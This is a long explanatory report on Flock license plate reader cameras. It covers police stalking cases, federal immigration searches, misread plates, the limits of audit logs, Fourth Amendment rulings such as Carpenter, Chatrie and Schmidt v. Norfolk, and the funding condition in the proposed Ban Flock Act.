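Police officers have used license plate readers to follow their wives and ex-girlfriends, and outside agencies have searched cities' cameras for immigration enforcement in violation of those cities' policies. Audit logs have helped prove many of these cases, but often a victim or a reporter noticed the misuse first, and nobody knows how common it is. Innocent drivers have also gone to jail after police drew the wrong conclusion from a photograph.

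### Officers who tracked people they knew

By August 2026, authorities had charged at least 50 law enforcement officers with unauthorized use of plate readers or accused them of it, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. The number of such cases could be higher, because authorities had not specified the alleged targets in some of the others.

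Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, couldn't understand how her ex-boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, always seemed to know where she was. She bought a hidden-camera detector and had mechanics look for trackers on her car. In July 2024 he admitted in a text that he had used a "Flock camera" and said he wouldn't look again. She asked for a restraining order, but a judge denied it because she couldn't prove ongoing abuse.

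The audit log contained the proof, but she had no way to see it, and any department employee who reviewed it would have been checking on the chief, their own boss. Months later she entered her plate on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. It showed that the chief had looked up her car and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

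Sightings can reveal places a victim has kept secret. A police lieutenant in Kansas learned where his ex-wife took their children to day care, which she had hidden from him out of fear. He pleaded guilty to stalking and computer crime. In Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his then-girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. According to the criminal complaint, he admitted labeling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

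On September 23, 2026, prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five police officers with felonies and misdemeanors. One, an 18-year veteran, allegedly searched one person's plate more than 170 times in three months and left a note on the car, according to ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026). Another allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

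The Indianapolis police department found the suspicious activity itself and referred it to prosecutors, which is how Flock says the system should work. But the charges came about seven weeks after the Post's investigation, which gave departments a new reason to check for misuse. The veteran officer met one of the women in 2023, so some of his searches may have gone unnoticed for a long time.

Punishment also depends on state law. A former sheriff in Idaho searched for his wife's car several times a day and said he was checking the system's reliability. The state attorney general did not charge him, explaining that misuse of a plate reader isn't a crime by itself in Idaho.

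### Searches for immigration agents

In May 2025, 404 Media revealed that local police were searching Flock's network on behalf of ICE. Cox reports that Flock responded by stopping outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, and by adding a tool to block prohibited searches.

According to the Institute for Justice, agencies used Kettering, Ohio's system for 184 immigration-related searches in January 2026, although the police chief had promised that nobody would use the cameras that way. Police in Sparks, Nevada, received hot list alerts from ICE for immigration violations, contrary to their own policy.

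Federal agencies had also searched local records directly during Flock's trials. The Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had access, as did the border and immigration agencies, according to *Wyden Slams Surveillance Tech Company for Ineffective Protections for Oregonians*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

Woodburn, Oregon, a city with a large Latino population, has published the most detailed figures. Federal agencies ran 6,089 of the searches that included its cameras in 2025, according to *Oregon Sen. Jeff Merkley, Bernie Sanders and AOC Push Federal Ban* (McNamara, 2026). The Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) lists a total of 3,318,618 searches, which makes the federal share about 0.18%.

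| Who searched | Searches | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| State and local agencies outside Oregon | About 3.29 million | 99.04% |
| Oregon agencies, including Woodburn | About 26,000 | 0.78% |
| All federal agencies | 6,089 | 0.18% |
| Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations only | 384 | 0.01% |

These figures show that federal agencies could query a small city's records thousands of times, in a state whose law restricts help with immigration enforcement. They don't show that federal agents were looking for anyone in Woodburn. Only 306 of the 3.3 million searches covered Woodburn alone, and three Oregon police departments ran all 306. The federal searches also covered many other networks.

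Most of the federal searches probably found nothing in Woodburn either. The log includes every query that covered the city, even those from January 2025, when it had no cameras. Its first camera went up on March 3 and its second on May 26. In September and October, when the city had most of its eventual 23 cameras, less than 0.5% of all searches returned a result from them.

Other towns' logs almost certainly contain the same searches. Woodburn recorded 209 by the Border Patrol and 175 by Homeland Security Investigations. Flock told the Office of Senator Ron Wyden that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, and Homeland Security Investigations had run about 200 and 175 searches, respectively, in their entire trials. The Daily Herald's *Records* gives nearly identical numbers for Snohomish County, Washington. Adding up the towns' totals would therefore count the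 same searches many times. The Snohomish records also show at least 1,905 searches by postal inspectors, so federal searches are often not about immigration.

On the other hand, the 0.18% leaves out local officers who searched on behalf of immigration agents, because Woodburn's figures count them as state or local. According to data that Marek, of the Oregon Law Center, prepared for state legislators, Eugene's log for June 2025 recorded 197 searches by the Border Patrol and up to 340 by local departments around the country on behalf of immigration enforcement. The local number could be lower if some searches fall into more than one of her categories, but it also probably misses searches by officers who didn't mention immigration when they gave a reason.

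At least eight agencies in Washington State shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open*. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of ten other departments, which had not explicitly given it access. Washington law prohibits local police from giving immigration authorities nonpublic information for civil enforcement. After the Snohomish County records came out, Arlington's city administrator said the city was working with Flock, and working on its own controls, to comply with state rules.

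*Oregon Town Shuts Down License Plate Camera Network* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Woodburn turned off its cameras in November 2025 and later abandoned the network over fears that it could help federal agents make immigration arrests. The federal searches had stopped by June 24, but the city had no assurance that indirect searches would stop.

### Abortion and protest searches

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a sheriff's deputy in Texas had searched Flock's cameras nationwide for a woman and had given her abortion as the reason. According to the Institute for Justice, the search covered 83,000 cameras, and the deputy ran it at the urging of the woman's abusive partner. The sheriff told 404 Media that the woman's family feared for her life and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock also described it as a search for a missing person. The EFF later obtained records showing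 that deputies had opened a "death investigation" about the fetus.

A search for a missing person can therefore also serve a criminal investigation of that person. If the deputy had typed "missing person", reporters might never have noticed the search. In September 2026, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff of California asked Flock for information about searches related to reproductive health care and immigration (Porter, 2026, *Sen. Wyden presses Flock CEO over allegations of surveillance platform abuse*).

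Police have also run searches about political protests. Cox reports that police in California used Flock to investigate an "immigration protest", and that departments around the country used it to monitor the No Kings demonstrations against President Trump. The No Kings finding came from search logs the EFF had collected. 404 Media also reported that Flock had taught police in a company webinar how to monitor No Kings protesters.

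The webinar suggests that Flock supported using its system to monitor protests, so it would be hard to blame these searches on a few rogue officers. The purpose of an individual search is harder to determine from the logs. An officer who enters the name of a protest might be looking for a driver who hit a marcher, which is ordinary police work, or finding out who attended, which could scare people away from a lawful demonstration. A reviewer would need the case file to tell which it was.

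### Misread plates and wrong conclusions

Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida woman who testified at Hawley's hearing, spent 13 days in jail, more than three of them in solitary confinement. Smalley writes that data from a Flock reader was wrong. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) instead reports that officers relied on a Flock image and mistook an innocent driver's car for one that had been at the scene of a deadly accident.

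The second account fits the known facts better. Isaacs's car was the same model as the suspects' car, and the crime had happened a few miles away. Neither account suggests that the camera misread her plate or recorded her car in the wrong place. The camera apparently recorded her car correctly, and police then inferred that it was the car they were looking for. An audit would have found nothing improper about the search, because police were investigating a real death.

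A 2025 case in San Diego shows how AI can contribute to this kind of error. Officers looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking had no plate number, so they searched by the car's appearance. Flock's software returned a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Police arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. Officers had treated the match as an identification, even though a description can fit many cars.

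The Institute for Justice initially found 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed cameras led police to stop, detain or arrest the wrong person. Machine misreads caused about a third of them. In the rest, officers misinterpreted the data, entered the wrong plate or failed to remove a recovered car from a hot list. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake.

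In April 2024, a camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 as a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate and matched his truck to a stolen vehicle. Police stopped him at gunpoint and set a dog on him, according to the AI Incident Database's *Automated license plate readers (ALPR)* and the Institute for Justice. Officers are supposed to compare the photograph with the plate before a stop, and that check should have prevented this one.

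### How often the cameras misread plates

The Institute for Justice reports that Flock claims its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass, and calculates that this means more than a billion inaccurate readings a month. That figure is probably too high, because the other seven plates may include some the camera couldn't read at all, and an unread plate can't lead police to detain an innocent driver.

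The error rate can be much higher among alerts than among plates in general. In Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years for cars flagged as stolen or used in a felony, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,000. The figures go back to around January 2023, and Flock's software may have improved since then.

A camera can read most plates correctly and still be wrong in half its alerts or more, because so few cars are wanted. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the camera reads 99% of plates correctly. It will catch about 99 of the wanted cars. It will also misread about 10,000 plates, and if 1% of those misreadings happen to match a wanted plate, it will send 100 false alerts, about half the total.

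The more useful number for drivers is how often an alert leads police to stop the wrong person. The Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly publishes this, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. Oak Park is one suburb and ended its contract in August 2025, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. Even so, police should treat an alert as a reason to look closely at a plate, and it is far from enough to justify drawing a gun.

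### Exposed data and forgotten accounts

Flock's best-known security lapse exposed the camera locations that the researcher Joshua Michael mapped. Smalley reports that Michael says Flock sent him a cease-and-desist letter and told customers he was a malicious actor. His map doesn't include records of drivers' movements, which are much more sensitive than camera locations.

Drivers' records have been more clearly at risk from people and agencies whose access nobody had checked. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's Flock data, according to the Institute for Justice. The city shut down and covered its cameras. In Florida, police arrested a state trooper accused of sending data from Flock and other police databases over Snapchat.

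Former employees can also misuse the system. An investigator who left a Georgia sheriff's office in 2021 kept his Flock account and ran more than 60 searches over the next five years, according to *Cops left the force. They kept tracking people* (MacMillan, Harwell and Schaffer, 2026). Many of the searches were for a plate bearing his wife's middle name. Police charged him with stalking in July 2026, after a tip. The sheriff's office said it had not regularly audited who had access. MacMillan and colleagues found at least 11 cases around the country in which officials had discovered unauthorized users searching Flock databases.

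Closing an employee's account when they leave is one of the simplest safeguards. If some agencies fail to do this, they may also fail to catch an employee who abuses a valid account.

In Bangor, Maine, cameras made by another vendor, Leonardo, kept records past the state's 21-day limit, and the company's technicians couldn't fix the problem. This complicates the argument that software makes rules for plate readers easy to enforce.

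### What an audit log can and cannot detect

Audit logs are good for spotting patterns. A reviewer who sorts one by plate can spot a car that one officer keeps looking up, or 3 a.m. searches by someone on the day shift. In Little Rock, Arkansas, auditors found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plate 28 times in ten days, and the department fired him. In Habersham County, Georgia, internal audits exposed misuse by two deputies within about a month.

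Someone has to review the searches to catch misuse, though. Prosecutors in Indiana accuse a deputy of more than 6,000 illegal searches, and a Texas officer faces 100 felony counts after allegedly running more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Even a basic count of searches per plate would have revealed this kind of behavior early. According to Senator Ron Wyden's office, Flock told him that it did not proactively audit searches or check whether agencies gave valid reasons for them. Its Audit Assistance tool now does some of that work.

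A log is much weaker evidence of why someone searched. The Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says the three most common reasons entered there were "cj", "stolen" and "inv", which accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. "Inv" presumably means investigation, and most of the officers who typed it were probably investigating something, but an officer stalking an ex could type it too, and a reviewer couldn't tell the two apart from the log entry.

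A false reason is harder to catch than a vague one. The entry "welfare" in the Wisconsin case was plausible, since police do check on people's welfare. To expose it, a reviewer would have had to look for a matching call or report, or know that the plate belonged to the officer's girlfriend. The log also doesn't record what happens to the information afterward, and even a single search can do harm. A police officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, allegedly looked up an undercover investigator's car for a drug suspect.

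Another weakness is that the log can record the wrong person's name, as it would have when the Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login. Wyden concluded in October 2025 that Flock's filters for immigration and abortion searches were easy to get around.

In the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026), Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the group, argues that audits and supervisor approval would at most catch some offenders after the damage is done. He is right about audits as most departments have run them, but officers who expect to get caught may not misuse the system in the first place.

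### Clean audits and cases that outsiders found

Before Tempe, Arizona, ended its $80,000 contract, it audited its system every month and found no misuse, Gioino reports. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police but "the risk of misuse is too great."

The audits may have been right, since most officers probably never abuse the system and a department that checks every month is less likely to have a problem than one that never does. But most audits would come back clean even if audits missed a lot of abuse. If one Flock user in 280 had abused the system, ten times the rate implied by the Post's first count, an average agency with 20 users would still have about a 93% chance of having no abusers. Tempe's clean record is stronger evidence because its department is larger than average, but how much stronger depends on what the auditors compared the searches with.

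Outsiders have found many cases that departments missed. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters noticed unusual patterns in the sheriff's audit data, and police then arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a reporter's question led the sheriff to fire a deputy who had searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. Futurism reports that victims uncovered most of the first 14 stalking cases that the Institute for Justice collected.

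In the Pinellas case, the reporters found the evidence in the department's own log, but nobody at the department had acted on it. That supports giving the public some access to search records, with plates hidden from strangers but visible to the car's owner. A driver can recognize an unjustified search of their own car more easily than a sergeant who reads hundreds of entries with little to go on.

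Departments and their officers can also disagree about how common misuse is. In Niceville, Florida, investigators concluded that an officer had run 192 improper searches, and the department fired him. He told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. The chief said an audit had found only one person out of compliance. Both had a motive to give the account that favored them, but an outside auditor could determine whether other officers had also misused the system.

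### Why nobody knows how common misuse is

Flock says officers who misuse its technology are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The Post's 46 Flock cases amount to about one for every 3,000 users. But this counts only people who were caught, so the real share must be higher unless every abuser was caught.

The Post's count also rose to at least 100 police employees by late September, less than two months after its first investigation, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). Abuse almost certainly didn't double in that time; the newer count may include civilian staff, and many departments had started checking their logs.

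The states with the most known cases may just be the ones where people look hardest for misuse. Georgia had 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August, according to *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026). That is a third of the total, though Georgia has only about 3% of the US population. Georgia is Flock's home state and may have more cameras per person than most. It also has a law against misusing plate readers, which police can use to bring charges. Idaho has no such law, so an identical case there could end without an arrest and never reach the news.

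The database also mixes very different cases. It had grown to 279 entries by December, often with one entry for each officer. Some describe stalking, and others describe misread plates or cameras nobody could identify. One deputy got an entry for searching for himself. In Alexandria, Virginia, most of the 56 apparent violations involved a missing case number or an inadequate explanation. Such searches may have been proper police work with bad paperwork, so the total is a poor measure of how many people officers have stalked.

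The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* notes that nearly all of the officers in its stalking cases faced criminal charges and lost their jobs. This offers limited reassurance, because such cases often become public through arrests and firings. An officer whose chief quietly told him to stop would be missing from the list.

To estimate how often searches are improper, an independent reviewer could choose agencies at random, draw a random sample of searches from each, and check the case files to see whether each plate was related to the case. If the reviewer checked 3,000 such searches and found none improper, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. The reviewer should also sample by officer, because one obsessive user can make thousands of searches while a hundred others make one improper search each.

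A second method would test the audits. Researchers could take the cases that victims and reporters uncovered and check how many the department's auditors had already flagged. If auditors had caught five out of 20, they would probably be missing most abuse. The estimate would be rough, since victims tend to notice the most blatant stalking, which should also be the easiest for auditors to catch.

To show how often errors occur, departments could publish the number of alerts, how many involved a misread plate, how many led to a stop, and how many of those drivers police let go. Flock and its customers already hold much of this information. Until they release it, claims that misuse is rare or widespread will rest mostly on the cases that happened to become public.

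## Does tracking cars this way violate the Fourth Amendment?

Most judges who have ruled on the question say it does not. They have let police search license plate records without a warrant, mainly because fixed cameras record a car only at scattered points on public roads. A federal judge in Oklahoma disagreed in early October 2026, the same week the sponsors released the Ban Flock Act. Cases before two federal appeals courts could also change the law in those courts' regions.

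Ocasio-Cortez says the bill enforces a constitutional right to privacy. Senators of both parties have also said that the camera network could violate such a right, according to News From The States' *Flock surveillance cameras raise constitutional questions, bipartisan US senators say* (2026). The Constitution doesn't mention privacy, so the claim, as applied to police, depends mostly on the Fourth Amendment. It goes further than the courts have so far. But Congress can protect privacy even where the Constitution doesn't, so the bill doesn't depend on the claim being true.

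### What counts as a search

The dispute is mostly about whether looking up a car's past sightings counts as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If it does, police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Otherwise, the amendment doesn't apply, and police need no warrant or suspicion. To decide whether something is a search, courts generally ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

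The Supreme Court's older precedent favors the police. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and used it to help follow a car to a cabin. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone who looks can see where a driver on public roads is going. It left open whether "dragnet-type" surveillance would need a different rule.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. The Court ruled against the police because they had physically intruded on the car. That reasoning doesn't protect drivers photographed by a camera on a pole. But five of the nine justices, in concurring opinions, thought that tracking a car for so long invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy.

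The Court adopted that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Without a warrant, police had obtained 127 days of cellphone location records from one phone company, with an average of 101 location points a day. The Court held that obtaining them was a search. It was troubled that such records let police look up past movements, cost almost nothing to obtain and covered everyone with a phone, not only suspects. It compared the tracking to an ankle monitor, as Sanders now does with plate readers. But it called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

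### Two hours of phone data

On June 29, 2026, the Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence warrant", a warrant for a company's data on phones near a crime scene around the time of the crime. The Court held that police conducted a search when they got Okello Chatrie's location history from Google, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The vote was 6 to 3, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

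Police had sought only two hours of data in the geofence case, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). Because two hours of data is also a very incomplete record of someone's life, the ruling weakens one of the main defenses of plate readers, that a few sightings are too incomplete to count as a search.

Defenders can still argue that a car differs from a phone, because a phone goes with its owner into bedrooms and doctors' offices, while a plate reader photographs only the outside of a car on a public road. *Jones* suggests that this difference isn't decisive, since five justices would have protected a car's movements. But the tracker in *Jones* recorded the car's location continuously, while Flock's cameras record a car only when it passes one of them.

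### The planes over Baltimore

The closest precedent on tracking a whole city's movements comes from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Baltimore police hired a contractor to fly planes that photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, and the contractor kept the images for 45 days.

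In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a closely divided court held that police would probably violate the Fourth Amendment if they looked at the aerial images without a warrant. People appeared only as dots, but officers could follow a dot home and work out who lived there. The majority accepted that people expect street cameras to film them, or a police officer to tail them for a while, but thought that recording everyone's outdoor movements for 45 days went far beyond that.

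Critics of Flock can point out that its cameras read the plate, so police don't have to work out which car a blurred dot represents. Defenders can respond that the planes recorded whole journeys. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) describes the company's records as "discrete, point-in-time observations".

### *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*

The main test of the Baltimore ruling is a lawsuit by two Virginia drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. The Institute for Justice represents them. Norfolk's Flock cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times and Arrington's 325 times in four and a half months, according to WHRO (2026), the local public broadcaster.

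Norfolk had 176 cameras in 75 clusters and kept sightings for 21 days. In *Schmidt v Norfolk* (2026), Judge Mark Davis ruled that the plaintiffs, Schmidt and Arrington, could challenge the city's practice of photographing cars, because the cameras captured theirs almost every day, but not its searches of the records, because police had never looked up their cars outside the lawsuit.

Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He reasoned that photographs nobody looks at don't reveal anyone's movements, but he didn't rest his decision on that. He concluded that even if police did look, they would learn far less than the "whole" of a person's movements, the standard he drew from *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case.

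The plaintiffs' cars were among the 5% that the system recorded most often, but it matched their full plates only two or three times a day on average. The phone records in *Carpenter* had 30 to 50 times as many points. On days with more than one match, the matches were typically 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Davis compared this to looking at one of the Baltimore photographs through a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it.

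Schmidt and Arrington argued that police could fill the gaps with other information, such as doorbell video, to reconstruct a driver's life. Davis replied that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the cameras themselves track anyone. In Baltimore, the planes had already recorded where the dot went, and officers needed outside information mainly to identify it.

That distinction is reasonable when a detective combines information by hand, but it is harder to maintain when software does it, as Flock Nova does when it links plates to police reports and public records. Davis limited his ruling to Norfolk's system as it was at the time. Asked whether the cameras had become too intrusive, he answered, according to WHRO, that "at least in Norfolk, Virginia, the answer is: not today."

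### The Norfolk appeal

The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which can decide how far its Baltimore ruling extends. Their lawyers filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on April 13. A week later the ACLU, its Virginia affiliate and the EFF filed a supporting brief. They argue that plate readers collect sensitive location data about people not suspected of wrongdoing and pool it in large, connected databases with inconsistent retention periods, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*.

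EPIC emphasized what police can infer by combining sightings with other data, the argument Davis had rejected. Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* asks the court to recognize the program as a search, which would subject it to constitutional limits. The appeal appears to be still pending.

*Chatrie* came five months after Davis's decision and probably helps the plaintiffs. If obtaining two hours of phone data can be a search, police can conduct one without capturing all of someone's movements. The Fourth Circuit could still decide that *Chatrie* applies only to phones, or that people whose records nobody has searched have no claim.

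### The Oklahoma ruling

Judge Sara Hill called plate readers a dragnet in her October decision, *United States v. Kyle*. A reader on the patrol car of Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy, picked up a passing car. He followed it and searched for its plate in Flock, giving "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. At that point he knew only that the car had a California plate, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026).

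The search returned more than fifty sightings of the car in several states over a month. They showed that the car had driven from Oklahoma toward the California–Arizona border and then back east. Alaniz stopped the car, and officers found evidence in it.

Hill held that searching the database was a Fourth Amendment search and that doing it without a warrant violated the driver's rights, so she barred prosecutors from using the evidence. She wrote that a friend might mention seeing you drive past a store last week, but nobody expects a stranger to produce a log of their car's movements for the past 30 days, with photographs. She called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". She relied on *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

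The ruling has limited effect for now. A federal trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and Hill did not order anyone to take down a camera. Her ruling also concerned a search of stored records, so it offers little help to people who object to hot lists or to the photographing itself.

Hill and Davis disagreed even though the numbers of sightings were similar. At two or three matches a day, a search of Norfolk's 21 days of records would return about 40 to 60 sightings of Schmidt's or Arrington's car, compared with the fifty-odd in Oklahoma. But Hill was reviewing a search that an officer had actually run, with almost no reason, across several states. She could also draw on *Chatrie*.

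### How other courts have ruled

Flock expects an appeals court to overturn Hill's decision, which it says contradicts "the overwhelming weight of authority" (Tom Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, Newsweek, 2026). The company is right that most rulings favor it. In September 2026, federal judge Virginia Phillips in California held that querying Flock's database is not a search. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He said the database offers snapshots, not round-the-clock surveillance, and that a judge may not speculate about what Flock might be able to do in the future.

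State law has not been an easy alternative for challengers. In October a California trial court dismissed a suit challenging San Jose's searches under the state constitution. Nishar and Crocker (2026) reported the loss in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*. EFF lawyers had worked on the case with the ACLU of Northern California.

The number of rulings makes the law look more settled than it is, though. Many of the earlier cases involved very few sightings of the defendant's car. Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio surveyed them and included one with two images, one with three locations and one with "five or six" results. The largest clear total was 106 sightings over four and a half months, less than one a day. Calabrese also allowed the evidence in his own case, *United States v. Sturdivant*,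 but he called the question "close and difficult". He warned that the technology had made a "qualitative leap forward" that put evidence at risk if police didn't get a warrant.

Some searches also expose many people who never appear in court. In a Virginia robbery case, an officer searched Flock for cars that matched a description and manually reviewed the 2,500 photographs it returned, the most it would show, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough*. The court considered only the few that showed the suspect's car, since a defendant can generally assert only his own Fourth Amendment rights. The other drivers probably never knew about the search, so they were unlikely to sue.

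The next important ruling may come from a Texas case. Police linked Charles Brownlee to five armed robberies near Dallas in 2024 by using Flock to compile what they called a "pattern of life" from his travels. He is serving 60 years. His lawyer told the Fifth Circuit on October 5 that "no mortal human has ever possessed" such power to reconstruct someone's movements (Runnels, 2026, *Texas man seeks to have armed robbery conviction tossed*). A decision would bind federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Brownlee could win the constitutional argument and still stay in prison, because courts often admit evidence if police reasonably relied on the law as it stood at the time.

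### One commuter's sightings

An example shows why judges find it hard to say when separate sightings become a search. Suppose a woman drives to work five days a week and passes one camera each way, so her town records her ten times a week. The town then adds cameras until she passes five each way. On weekends, cameras in other towns record her eight times, and her local police can see those sightings only through a network search. The last row shows a phone that produces records at the rate in *Carpenter*.

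| Records searched | Kept 7 days | Kept 21 days | Kept 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her town, one camera each way | 10 | 30 | 43 |
| Her town, five cameras each way | 50 | 150 | 214 |
| Five cameras each way, plus other towns | 58 | 174 | 249 |
| A phone, at 101 points a day | 707 | 2,121 | 3,030 |

More cameras help police reconstruct her route, but their spacing matters more than the total. If all five are on the same highway, the 214 sightings mostly record her trips to work. Davis thought that even ten cameras a day would not amount to an ankle monitor, so he would probably find no search at any of the totals in the first two rows. He acknowledged in a footnote that cameras at one street corner after another might bring a case close to the GPS tracking in *Jones*.

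Keeping records longer reveals habits. If her town keeps them for a week, police can see that she drove past a church on one Tuesday evening. With 30 days of records, they can see four or five such trips and may guess that she attends the Alcoholics Anonymous meeting in Marlow's example. Davis answers that an ordinary police camera outside the church could reveal the same thing, and that *Carpenter* was about learning all such facts about a person, not just one. But under Alabama's five-year limit, passing even one camera each way would leave about 2,600 sightings, roughly the number of location records a phone produces in 26 days.

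The network search adds only 35 sightings to the 30-day total, but they may be the most revealing ones. Her neighbors already know about her commute, but they might not know about a trip to a clinic two counties away. These sightings make her case more like *Kyle*, where the records tracked a car across state lines. Davis analyzed only Norfolk's own cameras.

### Why judges may go to extremes

If a court required a warrant for more than 100 sightings, the town with five cameras each way could avoid the rule by deleting its records after 13 days. An officer also wouldn't know whether a search needed a warrant until they had run it and counted the results.

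Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor, sees a similar problem with a rule based on how many cameras a town has, since police could stay just under the limit. He also thinks judges would struggle to say when combining records becomes a search, because connecting facts used to be considered good police work. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, he argues that a coherent rule must treat checking these public-road records as either always a Fourth Amendment search or never one. He expects courts to split sharply between those two positions.

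A rule that always requires a warrant for historical records would be simple to follow, and *Chatrie* makes it more plausible than it was a year ago. But police would then need a warrant even to check whether a car passed one camera yesterday, which is hard to reconcile with *Knotts*. A rule that never requires a warrant would be equally simple, but it would let police search the records without one even if a city put a camera on every corner.

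### What a court could do, and what Congress could do

Congress can set a time limit of 48 hours or ten days because it seems like a sensible compromise, without having to derive it from the Constitution, and can change it later. It can also require audits, restrict sales of data and ban cameras that courts consider constitutional.

Even if challengers won completely in court, the cameras would probably stay. *Carpenter*, *Chatrie*, the Baltimore case and *Kyle* were all about police access to records, so the most likely result is a warrant requirement for searches of past sightings. Cameras could keep photographing everyone and checking plates against hot lists.

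A warrant rule would also allow police to act in emergencies, because courts let them search without a warrant when someone is in immediate danger. The Ban Flock Act, by contrast, has no reported emergency exception for federal agencies.

A Supreme Court ruling against this kind of tracking would bind every police department in the country, including those in towns willing to give up federal money to keep their cameras. A new majority in Congress could easily repeal the Ban Flock Act, but not the ruling. However, the ruling would restrain only government, so a shopping center could keep its cameras, although police might need a warrant to search its records.

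Courts are less useful to people who are never charged with a crime. If a police officer looks up his ex-wife's car, for example, she has no trial at which to get the evidence excluded. She could sue for damages if she found out. Congress can make such suits easier, as the Ban Flock Act would for violations by federal agencies, but it cannot change the rule that plaintiffs in federal court must show a real injury. That rule kept Schmidt and Arrington from challenging searches that nobody had run on them.

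Laws can also affect how judges read the Constitution. Davis treated Virginia's statute, which limits retention to 21 days and restricts the reasons for a search, as some evidence that the public finds cameras reasonable within those limits. This gives some support to Jake Hoffman, the Arizona senator who opposed regulation because it would legitimize the searches. By the same logic, a national ban would be evidence that Americans expect privacy from these cameras, and would strengthen Ocasio-Cortez's constitutional claim.

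## Would the funding condition work, and can the bill pass?

The funding condition would probably persuade most cities to give up their cameras if federal agencies enforced it, because the grants are worth far more than the cameras. The condition is also the part of the bill most open to a constitutional challenge and the part Republicans are least likely to support. A bill that limited only federal agencies would have a better chance of passing.

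### What a city would lose

Tempe's contract with Flock was worth $80,000. A city of its size, about 190,000 people, typically gets more than $1 million a year from the Department of Housing and Urban Development's community development grants alone. Tempe also uses federal money to subsidize rent for roughly a thousand households. At $1,000 a month each, the subsidies would total $12 million a year, or 150 times the camera contract.

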